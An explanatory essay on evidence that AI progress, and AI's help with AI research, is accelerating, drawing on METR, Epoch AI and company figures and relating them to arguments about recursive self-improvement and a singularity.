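Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI capability. The exception was WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. The other three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where AI companies can train models by trial and error because a computer can check the answers. Models can't use external tools on WeirdML V2, and recent trial-and-error training hasn't focused on working without them. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before companies began training models to reason at length,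 so it could have missed a modest acceleration on that measure.

The strongest evidence of a recent change comes from inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks interviewing employees and studying internal data, including results for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results:

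| Comparison | Rate since October 2025 relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR judged that Anthropic's models are probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The speed-up across all developers was smaller, for which METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

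Patterns other than a steeper line could also produce these figures. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the public models' scores, taken alone, could reflect a single jump with one powerful model, Claude Mythos, and the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models make that harder to believe, because they continue the steeper line. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope adds more progress every year, while a jump happens only once.

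All these comparisons assume that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If points near the top of the index were easier to gain, steady progress would look like acceleration. Comparing developers might help rule this out. An uneven scale would make every developer's line steepen at the same score, whereas a real speed-up would make each line steepen when that developer's research became faster.

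### How much of the research AI already does

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Google gave less detail, but said that its staff use AI in almost all work that involves writing code, and to varying degrees in technical design and in coming up with research ideas.

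In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have a fully fledged automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to train or release a model.

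OpenAI's later figures vary by task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and 79% of checks on training runs. But they fail 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

None of these shares measures how much faster research has become. AI might write most of the code while people spend as long as before deciding what to build and checking whether it works. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than its output of code and experiments. Suppose Anthropic's 26% represents tasks that used to take 26% of its researchers' time, and no task can be skipped. If AI did those tasks instantly and people moved to the other 74%, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require AI to help with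 the remaining work.

Anthropic's estimate is higher than that. In August it said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the document was less definite, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold by mid-July, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from those models was low.

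Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a much smaller speed-up for 2026, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

### More money and chips, or help from AI

AI progress can speed up without help from AI if companies spend more on chips and staff. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, but a steady growth rate would produce steady progress on the index, so compute could explain an acceleration only if it began growing faster than before.

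According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change at Anthropic. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help, but suspects that other causes mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, its help alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. With the 1.4 figure for all developers, the same share would give about 1.3.

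People outside the company can't check this conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

The two causes also overlap, because AI's help requires chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers run up bills of up to $23,000 a day for coding agents. At that rate, one researcher would use nearly $6 million of computing power in 250 working days. A company that could no longer afford such bills would lose some of the speed-up, even if its AI were as capable as before.

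*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists the data that companies would need to publish to settle the matter:

- how quickly the compute needed for a given capability is falling inside each company
- how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI researchers
- what share of technical advances come from AI

If extra money were the main cause of a speedup, spending on chips and staff would have started growing faster, while the compute needed for a given capability would be falling at about the old rate. That compute would be falling faster than growth in staff and experiments could explain if AI's help were the main cause. Experiments should be counted separately because they can use most of the computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs.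 There is no public data on how much companies spend on running AI systems as researchers.

This method is imperfect because some new algorithms work best at large scale and extra compute can look like better software. A more direct test would be to give randomly chosen research teams an older AI model for a few weeks and compare their results with everyone else's. That would show how much the newer model speeds up the teams' work, though probably not how much faster the whole company progresses.

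Tadepalli calculates which information would be most useful for predicting an intelligence explosion. Knowing how quickly AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the simulations, compared with 24% for all the other quantities together. Companies could measure this rate more easily than their researchers' productivity.

Even an acceleration caused mainly by AI would be self-sustaining only if it continued with a fixed number of people and chips, and companies are now adding both. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that AI's help is still too weak to sustain an acceleration without these additions, but finds that it has been getting stronger.

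### Checkable tasks and open-ended work

Nearly all the evidence of acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers. METR has begun to test AI on research tasks that require more judgement, and the models have done worse on these. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

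Newsroom America adds that companies find it harder to train AI by trial and error on tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, such as choosing a new research direction. It is therefore uncertain how far progress on easily checked tasks carries over to these. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's more creative tests and wasn't surprised that AI did poorly on open-ended tasks, but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

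AI may still be improving at open-ended work even where its results are poor. Kinniment and colleagues find progress on tasks that are hard to score, too. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which AI was sometimes better than experts at predicting which research ideas would succeed, which is one kind of judgement an automated researcher would need.

AI also does worse on companies' real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares estimates of how long a task AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives nearly 27 hours for the best models in September, but OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes and Google's was about 9. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

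The 80% standard exaggerates this gap. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as missing information, no AI could reach 80% on tasks of any length. At the 50% standard, the 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks suggests that OpenAI's internal time horizon is roughly two hours. That is still less than a tenth of the 27 hours METR found on its own tasks. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than real work because they have a definite measure of success and no colleagues to consult.

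Faster progress on checkable tasks might be enough to speed up AI research, because much of that research consists of making programs run faster and models score higher. But the speedup could be brief. Suppose training a model depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's compute to zero, training would still use half as much compute as before. Efficiency would double and then stop improving until someone improved the other process. If that required a new research direction, AI's skill at checkable tasks might not help much.

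### What a measured acceleration would prove

No measurement over a few years can show that growth is singular. Suppose that the time horizon is 27 hours and will double in the next 3.6 months. If growth is exponential, the time horizon will reach 108 hours after 7.2 months. If growth is hyperbolic, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, it will become infinite after 7.2 months. But during the first 3.6 months, the two curves differ by at most about 6%, far less than the error in METR's measurements.

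Data from later months would soon distinguish these two curves, but it still couldn't show that growth was singular. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, whether growth is singular depends on the returns to improvement at every level of capability, and we can observe those returns only at the levels AI has reached.

Ord warned that an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence, since an AI could be perfectly reliable at the kinds of work METR tests and still be unable to think of a new approach.

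If AI progress is speeding up, this would fit Kurzweil's prediction that progress keeps accelerating. But the price-performance of AI chips shows no lasting acceleration, so the cause would have to be higher spending or better software. If the cause was AI's help with research, Kurzweil would be right that better tools speed up the making of the next ones, but this would not show that the singularity requires progress to have been accelerating before AI could help.

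For those who think self-improving AI is enough for a singularity, the measurements matter because they suggest that AI can already speed up AI research. The loop is still incomplete, since people choose the research directions and companies keep adding chips. Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on the growth rate continuing to rise. Each generation of AI could still design a better one even if the recent change was a single jump or progress continued at a steady rate.

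METR's findings are compatible with Thorstad's argument. The hypothesis Thorstad rejects requires growth to keep accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a year or so of faster progress on checkable tasks falls far short of that. The findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that bottlenecks already cancel out AI's help. METR found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. Even if the pace doubled once and never rose again, a level of AI that had been ten years away would then be five years away.
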